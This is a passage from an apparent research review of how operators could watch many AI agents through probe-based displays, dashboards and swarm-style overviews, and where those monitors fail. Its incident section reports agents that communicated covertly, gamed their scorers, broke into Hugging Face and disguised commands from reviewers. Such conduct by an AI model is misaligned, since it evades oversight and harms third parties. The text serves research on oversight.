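Natarajan and colleagues got much weaker results from the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model. The average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 where someone had explicitly told the model to lie, 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 for one set of lies told under pressure. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to score the lies lower than the honest answers.

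AUROC can be converted into the sensitivity measure d′ if the scores of honest and deceptive responses form two bell curves of equal width:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC).

An AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5, and an AUROC of 0.689 to a d′ of about 0.7. Radiologists who saw a mammogram for a quarter of a second also had a d′ of about 0.7.

A better-matched probe would help. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in performance. When they picked the best wording for each dataset after seeing the results, the average AUROC rose to 0.797. The best single probe, chosen beforehand, reached 0.721, the more realistic figure for an operator who does not know what kind of deception to expect. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of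 the ten datasets, so a probe can be excellent at recognising familiar kinds of deception.

Probes also respond to things other than deception. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully admitted that the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The standard probe marked the answer as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role. It also flagged many passages of fiction, a weakness that Avi Parrack and colleagues had confirmed in 2025.

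Results for agents depend heavily on the threshold the designer sets. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification in the records of agents at work. With a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the records containing falsification. With a stricter threshold that flagged 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. Halving the number of neutral turns shown in red would therefore mean missing two-thirds of the falsified records that the probe caught at the looser threshold.

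*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for false content were at least 80 per cent accurate on natural-language tests with a fixed threshold of 0.5. At that accuracy, a display that coloured answers by probe result would show up to one in five in the wrong colour.

### What one coloured word can tell an operator

These results mostly concern whole responses or records, while Nardo's proposal colours each token. The difference matters because a signal that is weak at every token can be strong when averaged over many tokens. Suppose a probe has a d′ of 0.3 at each token and the errors at different tokens are independent. Averaging over *n* tokens multiplies d′ by √*n*, so over 25 tokens it rises to 1.5. An operator would be close to guessing from one coloured word but would get useful evidence from half a second of output.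 In practice the errors at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

Signals do seem to be spread across tokens in some models. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect errors, tests both the last token and the average over all tokens because deeper models may distribute the signal among them. But *Don't Ask* (2026) shows that a single well-chosen token can be informative. It trained probes on averages over whole responses and also applied them to the marker that opens a response, before any content. In 23 of 32 combinations of model and concept, a probe's score at the marker correlated more strongly with its own score over the text that followed than with any other probe's.

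De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, measured directly which tokens a probe flags. They studied repetition loops, in which a model writes the same thing over and over until it reaches its length limit. Three models each gave ten responses to 3,630 prompts, and people checked where each loop in the test data began. De Negri and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of healthy responses would contain any flagged token. If a display had coloured the flagged tokens red, an operator would have seen this:

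| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for whole responses | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Red tokens more than 256 tokens before the loop | 6.3% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Red tokens in the last 256 before the loop | 18.6% | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| Red tokens inside the loop | 86.5% | 63.5% | 57.2% |
| Median position of the first red token | 172 before the loop | 137 before | 108 after |

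The three AUROCs are almost perfect, but they are a poor guide to what the operator would see. De Negri and colleagues showed this with a rule that flagged only the last token of responses that hit the length limit. Its AUROC was above 0.998 for all three models, although it could never give a warning in time.

At 50 tokens a second, the first red token would appear about 3.4 seconds before the loop in Apertus and 2.7 seconds before it in Llama, but 2.2 seconds too late in Mistral. Even in Apertus, more than four out of five tokens just before the loop would still be grey. On kinds of prompt not used in training, the share of loops with an early first alarm fell from 59 to 20 per cent in Llama and from 26 to 12 per cent in Mistral.

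Repetition is a much simpler failure than deception. It has a clear starting point, whereas a misleading answer may be made up of accurate words, so there is little reason to expect coloured tokens to work better for deception. A designer could instead colour whole sentences or an agent's complete command. Such a mark would carry more evidence but would appear only once the sentence or command was finished.

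### Two probes in one colour

Nardo suggested showing two probes at once, with hue for one and saturation for the other. Hue is what distinguishes red from green, and saturation is how strong or greyish the colour is. Geometry gives one reason to doubt this. Designers often arrange colours in a circle, with hue as the angle and saturation as the distance from a grey centre. Two colours with saturation *S* whose hues differ by an angle *θ* are then separated by

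2*S* sin(*θ*/2).

If a display shows one probe's score as hue and a second probe's score as saturation, the operator can't read the first score whenever the second is low, even if the first indicates a serious problem. On a colour circle where saturation is the distance from the centre, two hues 60 degrees apart are separated by 1 at full saturation and by 0.1 at a saturation of 0.1. At zero saturation, every hue is the same grey. Perceived colour does not follow this circle exactly, but hue does disappear as a colour turns grey.

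Psychologists also distinguish separable dimensions, which people can attend to one at a time, from integral ones, which they tend to perceive as a single quality. Colour and shape are fairly separable. In 1970 W. R. Garner and Gary Felfoldy had people sort cards by the lightness or the saturation of a coloured chip. They sorted more slowly when the other dimension varied independently, and faster when the two varied together. The interference disappeared when one chip carried the lightness and a second chip the saturation. Psychologists generally regard hue and saturation as integral too, so if a display showed one probe as hue and another as saturation, each would distract an operator trying to judge the other.

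The same research suggests that hue and saturation are better used together to show one score, so that a tile becomes both redder and more vivid as the score rises. Operators should read the score faster this way than if only hue or saturation changed. The length of a bar could then show a second score. If operators need to know when both scores are high, the software can check for this and mark the tile with a unique colour. Otherwise they have to search for a combination of features, which takes far longer than spotting a unique colour.

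### What people did with displays like these

Four user studies tested displays that are related to Nardo's, although only two of them used activations.

| Study | Source of the signal | What people saw | People | Limit on their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner (2024) | Probes on activations | Live bars beside a chat | 19 | Three open-ended tasks |
| Neural Transparency (2025) | Trait vectors | A ring of personality traits | 80 | Ten minutes of chat |
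| Levels of uncertainty (2026) | Word probabilities or the model's own estimates | Coloured words, a diagram or one bar | 192 | Eight questions |
| U-Lens (2026) | Mainly measures of how the model generated the text | A ranked list of doubtful passages | 18 | Five checks per text |

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat interface with a panel showing what Llama 2 Chat 13B seemed to represent about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For each reading, the software added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applied probes to the model's internal representation at the last token. By default, the panel displayed only the most likely category for each attribute, with a bar showing its percentage.

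The probes' accuracy on artificial conversations not used in training ranged from 94 per cent to 97 or 98 per cent, depending on the attribute. With real users, average accuracy over age, gender and education was 78 per cent after six turns. Average accuracy over all turns was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women.

The panel showed one man that the chatbot represented him as a woman, and the chatbot suggested dresses. The reading correctly showed the chatbot's mistaken representation of him, which is what an operator would need to see. Participants could also change a reading and see a new answer, and nearly half of them identified biased behaviour this way. Most participants had a background in science or technology, and they discovered the links between readings and answers by experimenting at their own pace.

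In the study by Karny and colleagues, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, and predicted its traits. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the chatbot's trait scores indicated, and less sycophancy and much less seriousness. About half of them then saw the scores in a sunburst, a ring of segments that extend further out for stronger traits.

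These errors are less serious than they sound. People's predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, so they had some idea which instructions would produce more of a trait. Karny and colleagues also judged the predictions against the trait scores rather than the chatbots' behaviour in conversation. They acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the same scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

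The sunburst had little effect on what people did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for those who did not, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar personalities. Those who saw it were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet they rated the display 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and reported more trust in the chatbot, 5.60 compared with 5.13. This is weak evidence that the display raised trust, because the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. But if an operator's display did raise trust in this way, the operator would be less watchful without being better informed.

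Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested something closer to coloured tokens. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model, which was wrong on four of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty, a second saw a single bar for the whole response, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw each uncertain word on a red background that was darker for greater uncertainty. The software calculated a word's uncertainty as 1 minus the probability the model gave that word. For words made of several tokens, it averaged across the tokens.

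People who saw coloured words agreed with the model 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for those who saw no display of uncertainty. They were no more accurate (64.8 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent) and no faster. When the model was wrong, 57.3 per cent of the group with coloured words agreed with it, compared with 51.7 per cent of the group without, although the effect of the model's correctness did not differ significantly between groups. Another drawback of the diagram was that people who saw it opened fewer links and did fewer web searches.

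One reason may be that a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model can give "large" and "big" similar probabilities in a correct sentence, yet give a wrong dose a probability near 1. Most of the sentence containing the wrong dose would then have a pale background, which might reassure the reader. This explanation is speculative. The groups also differed in how the software estimated uncertainty, so the study can't isolate the effect of colouring words.

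Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had more success with U-Lens, a display that directed people to particular problems. Each of their 18 participants checked one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. U-Lens highlighted doubtful passages, ranked them, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it. Participants could make five checks per text before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

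Participants finished in an average of 22.3 minutes with U-Lens and 28.8 with the labels. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on passages without an error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They judged 72.5 per cent of the passages correctly with U-Lens and 62.5 per cent with the labels, but this difference was not significant. U-Lens therefore helped people choose which passages to check much more than it helped them judge those passages. Six participants worried that it broke up their reading, and one said he would never check a sentence that it had left unmarked.

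None of these studies required people to make a judgement within seconds. Karny and colleagues limited the chat to ten minutes, but people could spend that time as they liked, and some found it too short. Villavicencio and colleagues let people consult the web before answering. The U-Lens study limited the number of checks, and each check took 2.65 minutes on average even with the better display. An operator with 20 seconds to stop an agent could not use any of these displays in the same way.

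### Pictures made from activations

Nardo's proposals for images and video would replace scores with pictures of what the model is representing. Developers would have to train software to translate a language model's activations into instructions for an image generator, which would have to add details of its own. If the model represents "animal", the picture must show a particular animal in a certain colour and pose, and an operator could not tell which of these details came from the model.

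A simpler picture is a grid with one coloured cell for each activation. Karny and colleagues printed a heat map of this kind for one layer of their model, although participants judged their chatbots with the sunburst. Such a grid adds nothing to the activations, but the order of the cells is arbitrary, and shuffling them would produce a different pattern from the same information. The shapes that people are good at recognising would therefore mean nothing unless the designer first placed related activations together.

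The closest experiments on people test feature visualisation, in which software generates an image that strongly activates one part of an image-recognition network. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues showed people several such images and asked which of two new photographs would also strongly activate that part. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the examples were instead photographs that strongly activated that part, people chose correctly 92 per cent of the time, and were faster and more confident. When they saw only one example, their accuracy fell to 65 per cent with a generated image and 73 per cent with a photograph.

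Roland Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task the same year. They asked people which of two patches in a photograph would change the activation more when covered. People were right 68 per cent of the time with feature visualisations, 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of example, and 60 per cent with no examples. Feature visualisations helped a little, but no more than simpler alternatives.

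These experiments used networks that process images, so the activations had a natural connection to pictures. A language model's activations may represent a plan, a doubt or a line of code, none of which has an obvious appearance. The results suggest that real examples, such as short extracts from earlier runs with similar activations, would help an operator more than generated pictures. But the operator would have to read the extracts, so reading speed would again be a limit.

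Video would leave less time for each picture. At 50 tokens a second, a new picture for every token would last 20 milliseconds, less than the 27 milliseconds at which Maguire and Howe's participants failed to detect a picture's meaning. Four pictures a second would be more manageable, but each would have to summarise more than 12 tokens. Combining hundreds of agents in one stream would also mix their activations, so the operator could not tell from a picture of a dangerous idea which agent to stop.

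### Misread displays and misleading ones

When an operator using one of these displays makes a mistake, either they misread the display or it showed the model's internal state incorrectly. Clearer colours and training can reduce misreading, but they can't correct a faulty probe.

Signal detection theory shows why. Suppose that a probe has a sensitivity of d′, and that the operator sees only its colour. If the operator's reading adds independent random error, with a standard deviation *r* times that of the probe's own scores, the sensitivity of the two together is

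d′ / √(1 + *r*²).

If the probe has a d′ of 2.5 and the operator's reading errors are as large as the probe's own errors (*r* = 1), the combined d′ is about 1.8, and a clearer display could recover much of the loss. If the probe has a d′ of 0.7, the combined d′ is still only 0.7 when the operator reads every colour perfectly. Only another source of evidence, such as the agent's log, could improve on that.

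A display can misrepresent a model's state even when its arithmetic is correct, for example because its label is wrong. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some probes presented as deception probes were in effect trained to detect lies, and one was trained on true and false statements about cities and translations. An operator who sees "deception: low" may conclude that an agent is honest when it is misleading people with true statements.

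The activations may also come from a different model than the one being supervised. *AgentDecept* ran its agents on Google's Gemini, but replayed the records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to GLM's activations. This is a reasonable way to monitor a model whose activations are not available, but the display would show how GLM responds to the record, which could differ from what was happening inside Gemini.

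A probe can also read a property accurately from activations that have little influence on behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested for this by shifting the model's activations in a probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers changed as expected. With the probes that read user attributes most accurately, the answers changed as expected for 80 to 93 per cent of the questions, depending on the attribute. With a second set, which read the attributes slightly less accurately, they did so for 93 to 100 per cent. A model might also come to behave badly without raising the probe's score, and the probe's accuracy on earlier examples would then be a poor guide to its current accuracy.

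Researchers could measure the two kinds of error separately in one experiment. They would ask operators which agent has the highest score, compare the answers with the scores on the screen, and compare those scores with what the agents did. Karny and colleagues compared people's predictions with the trait scores but did not compare the scores with each chatbot's conversations, so they could not tell how many of the 11 misjudged traits were the users' mistakes.

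## Showing many agents on one screen

An operator supervising many agents has to divide time among them, which was not a problem in studies where people watched a single model. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can manage at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two times. The neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after the operator turns to something else. The interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it going again.

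Their simplest example is a robot that travels in whatever direction the operator sets until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. Each cycle lasts IT + NT and takes up IT of the operator's time, so the robot needs a share IT/(IT + NT) of the operator's attention. The fan-out is the number of such shares that make up a whole:

FO = (IT + NT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

The 1 stands for the robot the operator is dealing with, and NT/IT is the number of other robots that can work in the meantime. If a coding agent works for ten minutes before it needs an answer or a correction, and the developer takes two minutes to give one, the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6.

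A long neglect time can be misleading, because slowing a robot down lengthens it without making the robot any better at the task. A robot can also move quickly towards its target and into a dead end, and appear effective until it has to back out. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often noticed such problems before the robot detected them. A coding agent that is pursuing the wrong approach poses the same difficulty, because it keeps producing code and appears to need no attention.

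Interaction time is hard to observe because much of it is thinking, so Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* calculates it from the fan-out and the time a robot stays active. If each coding agent stays active for 12 minutes per instruction and a developer can keep four active, each interaction takes 12/4 = 3 minutes of attention. If typing and reading take only two of those minutes, the third may be spent remembering what the agent was doing. The time spent remembering tends to grow with the number of agents, so the fan-out formula can overestimate how many a person can manage.

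### When several agents need help at once

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each agent just as it needs attention. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the formula also leaves out false alarms. If each coding agent raised one false alarm per cycle, and the developer needed a minute to dismiss it, the fan-out would fall from 6 to 10/3 + 1, or about 4.3.

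In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

A vehicle's waiting time includes the time the operator takes to get their bearings, the time the vehicle spends queued behind others, and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. In a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, including these waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft one operator could handle by up to 67 per cent, and failure to notice was the largest source of delay. The number fell by 36 per cent even when the aircraft were highly automated and needed a person only for exceptions.

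Queueing theory can estimate the second kind of wait for the coding agents. Suppose the agents need help at random times and the help varies in length, but the averages are still ten and two minutes.

| Agents running | Average wait before the developer starts to help | Fan-out with this wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 minutes | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 minutes | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 minutes | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 minutes | 3.1 |

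The predicted fan-out equals the number of agents when there are four, so queueing alone reduces the developer's capacity from six agents to four. Capacity falls further if the agents' problems have a common cause. If a shared test server failed and stopped all six agents at once, the last would wait ten minutes and the average wait would be five, giving a fan-out of about 2.4.

Waiting for the supervisor's attention is also more dangerous for some agents than for others. A robot that has stopped at a tree can wait safely, but an agent that is deleting the wrong files keeps deleting them. For fast oversight, the neglect time has to be how long an agent can go on making a mistake before it does serious harm. If that is 30 seconds and checking an agent takes 10 seconds, one person can supervise 30/10 + 1 = 4 agents. The earlier estimate of up to 30 agents, based on Senders's sampling rule,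 allowed only a third of a second for each look.

### One person and a hundred robots

Reported robot teams range from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. Larger groups need a different division of labour. The OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), run by the US military research agency DARPA, considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on multi-agent automation, a person giving one instruction at a time cannot choose routes, prevent collisions, assign objectives and restore radio links for every robot in such a team before the situation changes again.

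Julie Adams and colleagues (2023) studied one OFFSET team's commander during field exercises at military training sites. The commander supervised a swarm of about 100 robots of different types through a virtual-reality display, and could choose and adjust tactics for part of the swarm. Software then selected robots for each tactic and planned their movements. The researchers used body sensors to estimate the commander's workload. It frequently crossed the threshold for overload, usually for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions.

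The study shows that one person can direct 100 robots when software handles the individual vehicles, but it doesn't show that the person can notice a fault in any one of them. The evidence comes from a single team's own commander, so less practised operators may do worse.

Another OFFSET team had a separate person monitor individual robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five human roles that emerged over five large field experiments. The swarm commander followed the mission on a display but gave the swarm no direct orders. A swarm operator turned the mission plan into tactics, and a "swarm health engineer" watched the communications network and the condition of individual robots. The operator could ask the engineer to investigate an error or take command of one robot. A company with 200 AI agents could divide the work similarly, so the person directing the project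 would not also have to watch for faults.

Experience with underground exploration robots suggests that people remain useful even when designers expect to do without them. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team's entry in a DARPA contest that allowed one human supervisor per robot fleet. The team designed its fleet to run almost entirely by itself, but at the first field event the supervisor discovered that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for objects they had found. The supervisor's workload also rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface.

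### Reading a group from its movement

An observer can recognise what a swarm is doing from its movement, without following any one member. Phillip Walker, Michael Lewis and Katia Sycara tested this in 2016 with three common behaviours amid background noise. In rendezvous the robots gather at one place, in flocking they move in a common direction, and in dispersion they spread out. People were good at recognising all three, and found rendezvous the easiest. How well they recognised flocking depended on how long they watched.

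A 2021 study by Karina Roundtree and colleagues compared two ways of displaying several robot collectives: showing every individual member, or representing each collective as a whole. The researchers concluded that the second, more abstract display gave operators a better understanding of what was going on. This fits the four-item limit on tracking, since an operator may be able to follow four groups but not the 200 members inside them.

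These results do not transfer directly to AI agents because software agents, unlike robots, have no physical position. In Nardo's swarm picture, a designer would have to decide what position means. If agents moved closer together whenever they exchanged messages or worked on the same files, a rendezvous would mean that they had begun to cooperate. Random placement might produce striking patterns that meant nothing. Walker's participants also knew which three behaviours to expect, whereas an operator may have no name for the group behaviour that matters.

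### How developers watch several coding agents

Developers already run small groups of AI agents, usually without a display designed for this. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at one research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once, and asked them to demonstrate their setups. Eight of them typically ran three sessions at once. The most anyone had run in their usual setup was eight sessions, although one person also used a cloud service to delegate small, separate problems across 20 sessions.

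Ten of the 14 kept every active session where a single glance could reach it:

- Five divided their main screen among two to four sessions. They noticed most changes of status, but the windows became so small that details were easy to miss.
- Three placed a code editor beside a stack of chat or command windows, and gave one main session more space than the others.
- Two stacked command windows in one view and watched the small spinning symbols on the tabs to see which agents were working.

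The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between screens to check on them. With every arrangement, people who turned away from an agent even briefly often missed an update.

The developers stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, met an error, or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but the developers missed these most often. Some agents waited for an answer until the developer happened to look at the right window.

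Developers may miss updates partly because the cue is hard to notice. A developer who watches for a spinner to stop is looking for the absence of movement, and visual search experiments suggest that people find a missing feature less easily than an added one. It would be easier to notice a whole window turning yellow when an agent has a question. Long and colleagues did not test this explanation in their interviews. They also asked people about missed updates without counting them, so they give no miss rate.

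### Four tools for supervising several agents

ParallelPilot, the tool that Long and colleagues built after the interviews, shows each task as a card with a short summary of the agent's activity. The card is blue while the agent works and green once the agent reports that it has finished. When the agent asks a question, the card turns yellow and blinks, and the developer can open the session with one click to answer. The display refreshes about every 2.5 seconds and uses a language model to identify which agents need attention, so warnings appear somewhat after the event.

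Sixteen developers did one set of coding tasks with ParallelPilot and another without it. With the tool, they completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute, and the peak number of agents they ran at once averaged 3.25, compared with 2.31 without it. They also rated their awareness of when an agent had finished or needed them at 6.19 out of 7, up from 3.63. Their rating of how well their interventions redirected an agent hardly changed, at 4.13 compared with 3.94. We can't tell how much of the gain in speed came from the display, because ParallelPilot also planned the work and warned of tasks that would conflict.

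Some participants felt they understood the work less well when the tool kept track of it for them. Without the tool, they had to reconstruct what the agent was doing each time they switched sessions. One participant said the tool's plan made them less likely to ask follow-up questions and inspect the work closely. An overview may therefore help people notice a waiting agent sooner but make them take longer to judge what it has done.

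*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) draws agents as workers in a pixel-art office, each with its own desk. Opening a desk shows a feed of the agent's reasoning and actions, a timeline, its files and its commands. The office makes it easy to find a particular agent, but a worker looks much the same whether the agent is doing good or bad work, so a supervisor will probably have to open the desk to find a fault.

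OrchVis puts goals in the foreground instead of agents. In an example from Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, a user plans a trip, and the display shows separate goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary. When the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the software highlights both goals and suggests repairs. It checks each goal against hard constraints, which the plan must meet, and soft ones, which are preferences, and calculates

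*S* = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints),

where λ is the weight given to preferences. If λ is 0.5, a plan that meets four of five hard constraints and every preference scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A plan that meets every hard constraint and no preferences scores only 1. Colouring goals by *S* would therefore make the plan that breaks a rule look better. OrchVis also reports whether each goal has been achieved, and that is the safer basis for a warning.

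*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) organises the record of a group of agents into three levels. The top level lists the group's successive plans and marks each action as completed, failed or not started. The second shows the steps within each action, and the third is the raw log. In a comparison with a plain chronological log, the extra levels were particularly helpful for finding bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see one log entry at a time.

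| Tool | People tested | What they did | Result with the tool and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParallelPilot | 16 | Supervised live coding agents for up to 20 minutes | 0.445 and 0.272 tasks completed per minute |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Answered questions about finished runs | 90 and 145 seconds per question; 93% and 80% correct |
| DiLLS | 12 | Looked for failures in finished runs for 20 minutes | 3.67 and 2.25 failures found |
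| OrchVis | None | No user study | None |

None of these studies measured how quickly or accurately people detect a fault while agents are running. ParallelPilot's participants supervised live agents, but Long and colleagues measured noticing by self-rating. AgentGUI's participants were timed on finished records, with guidance on where to look, and still needed a minute and a half per question. Part of the difference in accuracy between the tools came from one person, who scored 50 per cent with the comparison tool. Participants in the DiLLS study knew that every run had ended in a wrong answer, so they did not have to judge whether a run had failed.

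### Status labels and emoji logs

The simplest way to fit many agents on one screen is to reduce each to a label, such as "searching", "testing" or "finished". Nardo's emoji log does this with symbols that the model writes, so the operator sees the agent's own report of its work rather than a measurement of it.

Even an honest agent can warn only of faults that it recognises. An agent that misunderstands its instructions and deletes the wrong folder might mark the deletion with a broom icon, for tidying up, instead of a warning sign. If agents recognised three in ten of their faults and showed a warning sign for all three, an operator who relied on the signs would miss the other seven.

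One participant in the DiLLS study found this kind of error. The tool displays the agents' own judgements of whether each step made progress. She saw that a group of agents had revised its plan, found the same web address as before, failed again to get the information from it, and still counted this as progress. She could catch the mistake because the details were one click away and she had time to read them. Someone with 20 seconds and only the progress markers would probably have accepted the agents' judgement.

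Checking the results is more reliable where possible. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that breaks a task into criteria and looks for evidence in the agent's files as well as its record. In a test with small models that had to produce 15 files, a single audit raised one model's completion rate from 44 to 78 per cent. The test counted only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right.

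Labels are still useful for what actions do not reveal, such as what an agent intends to do next. They may be most useful alongside an independent record of the agent's actions. If an agent displays a magnifying glass for "searching" while the system records deletions, software can compare the two and turn the tile red. The operator would then see the contradiction at once without having to trust the symbol.

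### The July 2026 incident as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, reconstructed the episode with a researcher from Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

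One agent posted the first message on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand. By the end of 13 July the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files, an average of about one every six seconds. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to deceive the software that scored them. The attack grew out of this effort and began on 11 July. By that afternoon, roughly 60 per cent of the traffic on the board concerned it.

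An operator who opened the right agent's record could have seen that something was wrong, because agents reasoned openly about the board and recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. But the right record was hard to find. If 20,000 agents were running and 50 had joined the board, an operator opening records at random would have needed to read 277 to have an even chance of finding one of the 50. Reading 12 records would have been enough only after 1,200 agents had joined.

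METR did not test a live display, so any account of what an operator would have seen is inference. A wall of tiles showing each agent's current activity would probably not have helped. The agents communicated through a service they also used for legitimate work, so each might have appeared to be doing routine work. The wall's average colour would also have changed little, because even 1,200 agents are only 6 per cent of 20,000.

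A picture of the links between agents would have been more revealing. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, so the correct picture contained no links, and the first line would have appeared on an empty background, which is close to the ideal condition for pop-out. But 1,200 agents form 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 possible pairs, and a picture with a line for each would be a solid block. Drawing one line from each agent to the board would take only 1,200 lines, and a count of connected agents would show the growth even more clearly.

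A second pattern might have appeared when the attack began. Agents with different tasks began contacting the same outside company, so a display that positioned agents according to the outside systems they contacted would have shown hundreds of them gathering in one place. This resembles rendezvous, the behaviour Walker's participants recognised most easily. But the links would have given an earlier warning. The first message came more than two days before the attack began, so an operator who checked the links once an hour could have raised the alarm in time.

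The picture of links might also have exposed a coordinator. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. If the software recorded each message's sender and recipient, this agent would have stood out as a point with many lines leading from it.

All of this depends on someone having decided beforehand to record traffic between agents that were not supposed to communicate. A display limited to approved channels would have stayed empty. The agents also used other, smaller boards, and METR's data did not capture all of their communication. The records of individual agents were not fully reliable either, because some agents had disguised commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

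The links would also be much harder to interpret in a project where agents are meant to cooperate, because hundreds of lines would be normal and an operator would have to recognise an unusual arrangement among them. Nobody has measured how often people would miss a harmful arrangement, or how many harmless ones they would interrupt.

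## Display designs that make a fault easier to see

An unusual arrangement is easier to recognise if all the normal ones look alike. Designers of hospital monitors and industrial control rooms have worked on this for decades and tested their displays on anaesthetists, nurses and plant operators. None of the experiments in this section involved AI agents, so applying their results to agents is an inference.

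### Faults that change a shape

Most patient monitors show heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs as separate numbers and traces. To notice a problem, an anaesthetist has to read each one and compare it with a remembered normal value. A polygon display instead draws one spoke per variable from a common centre and joins the points. The designer scales the spokes so that normal values lie equally far from the centre and form a regular polygon. If blood pressure falls, one corner moves inwards and the polygon becomes lopsided. Psychologists call the polygon's regularity an emergent feature because it belongs to the whole figure, not to any single line, and they call a display that relies on such a feature a configural display.

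*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020) reviews an early test in which 13 trainee anaesthetists watched for changes. They responded faster and more accurately when the display showed a polygon, or markers that slid along scales, than when it showed numbers. The displays came from a commercial machine, but the manufacturer dropped the polygon from its next model because few customers used it.

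Scaling may have been part of the problem. Suppose one 50-millimetre spoke represents a normal heart rate of 70 beats per minute and another represents a normal oxygen saturation of 98 per cent. A harmless rise in heart rate to 77 moves the corner on its spoke by 5 millimetres, and a dangerous fall in saturation to 88 per cent moves its corner by about the same distance.

Later displays helped in some emergencies but not in others. Anaesthetists using a cardiovascular graphic detected a shortage of blood to the heart muscle 1.1 minutes after it began, compared with 3.1 minutes without the graphic. Jim Agutter and colleagues tested a display of this kind, which drew the circulation as a pipe, on 20 anaesthetists. It helped with that emergency, but people overlooked changes in the resistance of the blood vessels, and the designers had to make those parts more conspicuous. Andrade and colleagues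 point out that the design of some other studies favoured the new display. In one, the comparison group had to switch between four screens. In another, everyone used the numbers before the new display, so practice may explain the improvement.

Separate bars can have an emergent feature too. If a designer scales three bars so that their tops form a straight line when a process is healthy, a failure breaks the line. Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach (1988), in *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection*, found that a bar graph with a strong emergent feature supported better performance than a triangle that had outperformed weaker bar graphs in earlier research. Holt, Bennett and Flach (2015), in *Emergent Features and Perceptual Objects*, compared four displays by how fast and accurately people identified a system's state. A coordinate graph designed for the task ranked first,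 followed by bars and then numbers. A polar graphic ranked last, even though it joins the variables into one figure.

People also have to know what the feature means, and even that may not be enough. In *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory*, Sanderson, Haskell and Flach at first found no difference between displays in how quickly or accurately participants detected failures. They suspected that participants had not discovered what the emergent feature stood for, so they explained it in a second experiment. A difference in speed then appeared, but a different display was the fastest. Designers therefore have to test each display on operators, because theory does not reliably predict which will work best.

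### Showing what must stay true

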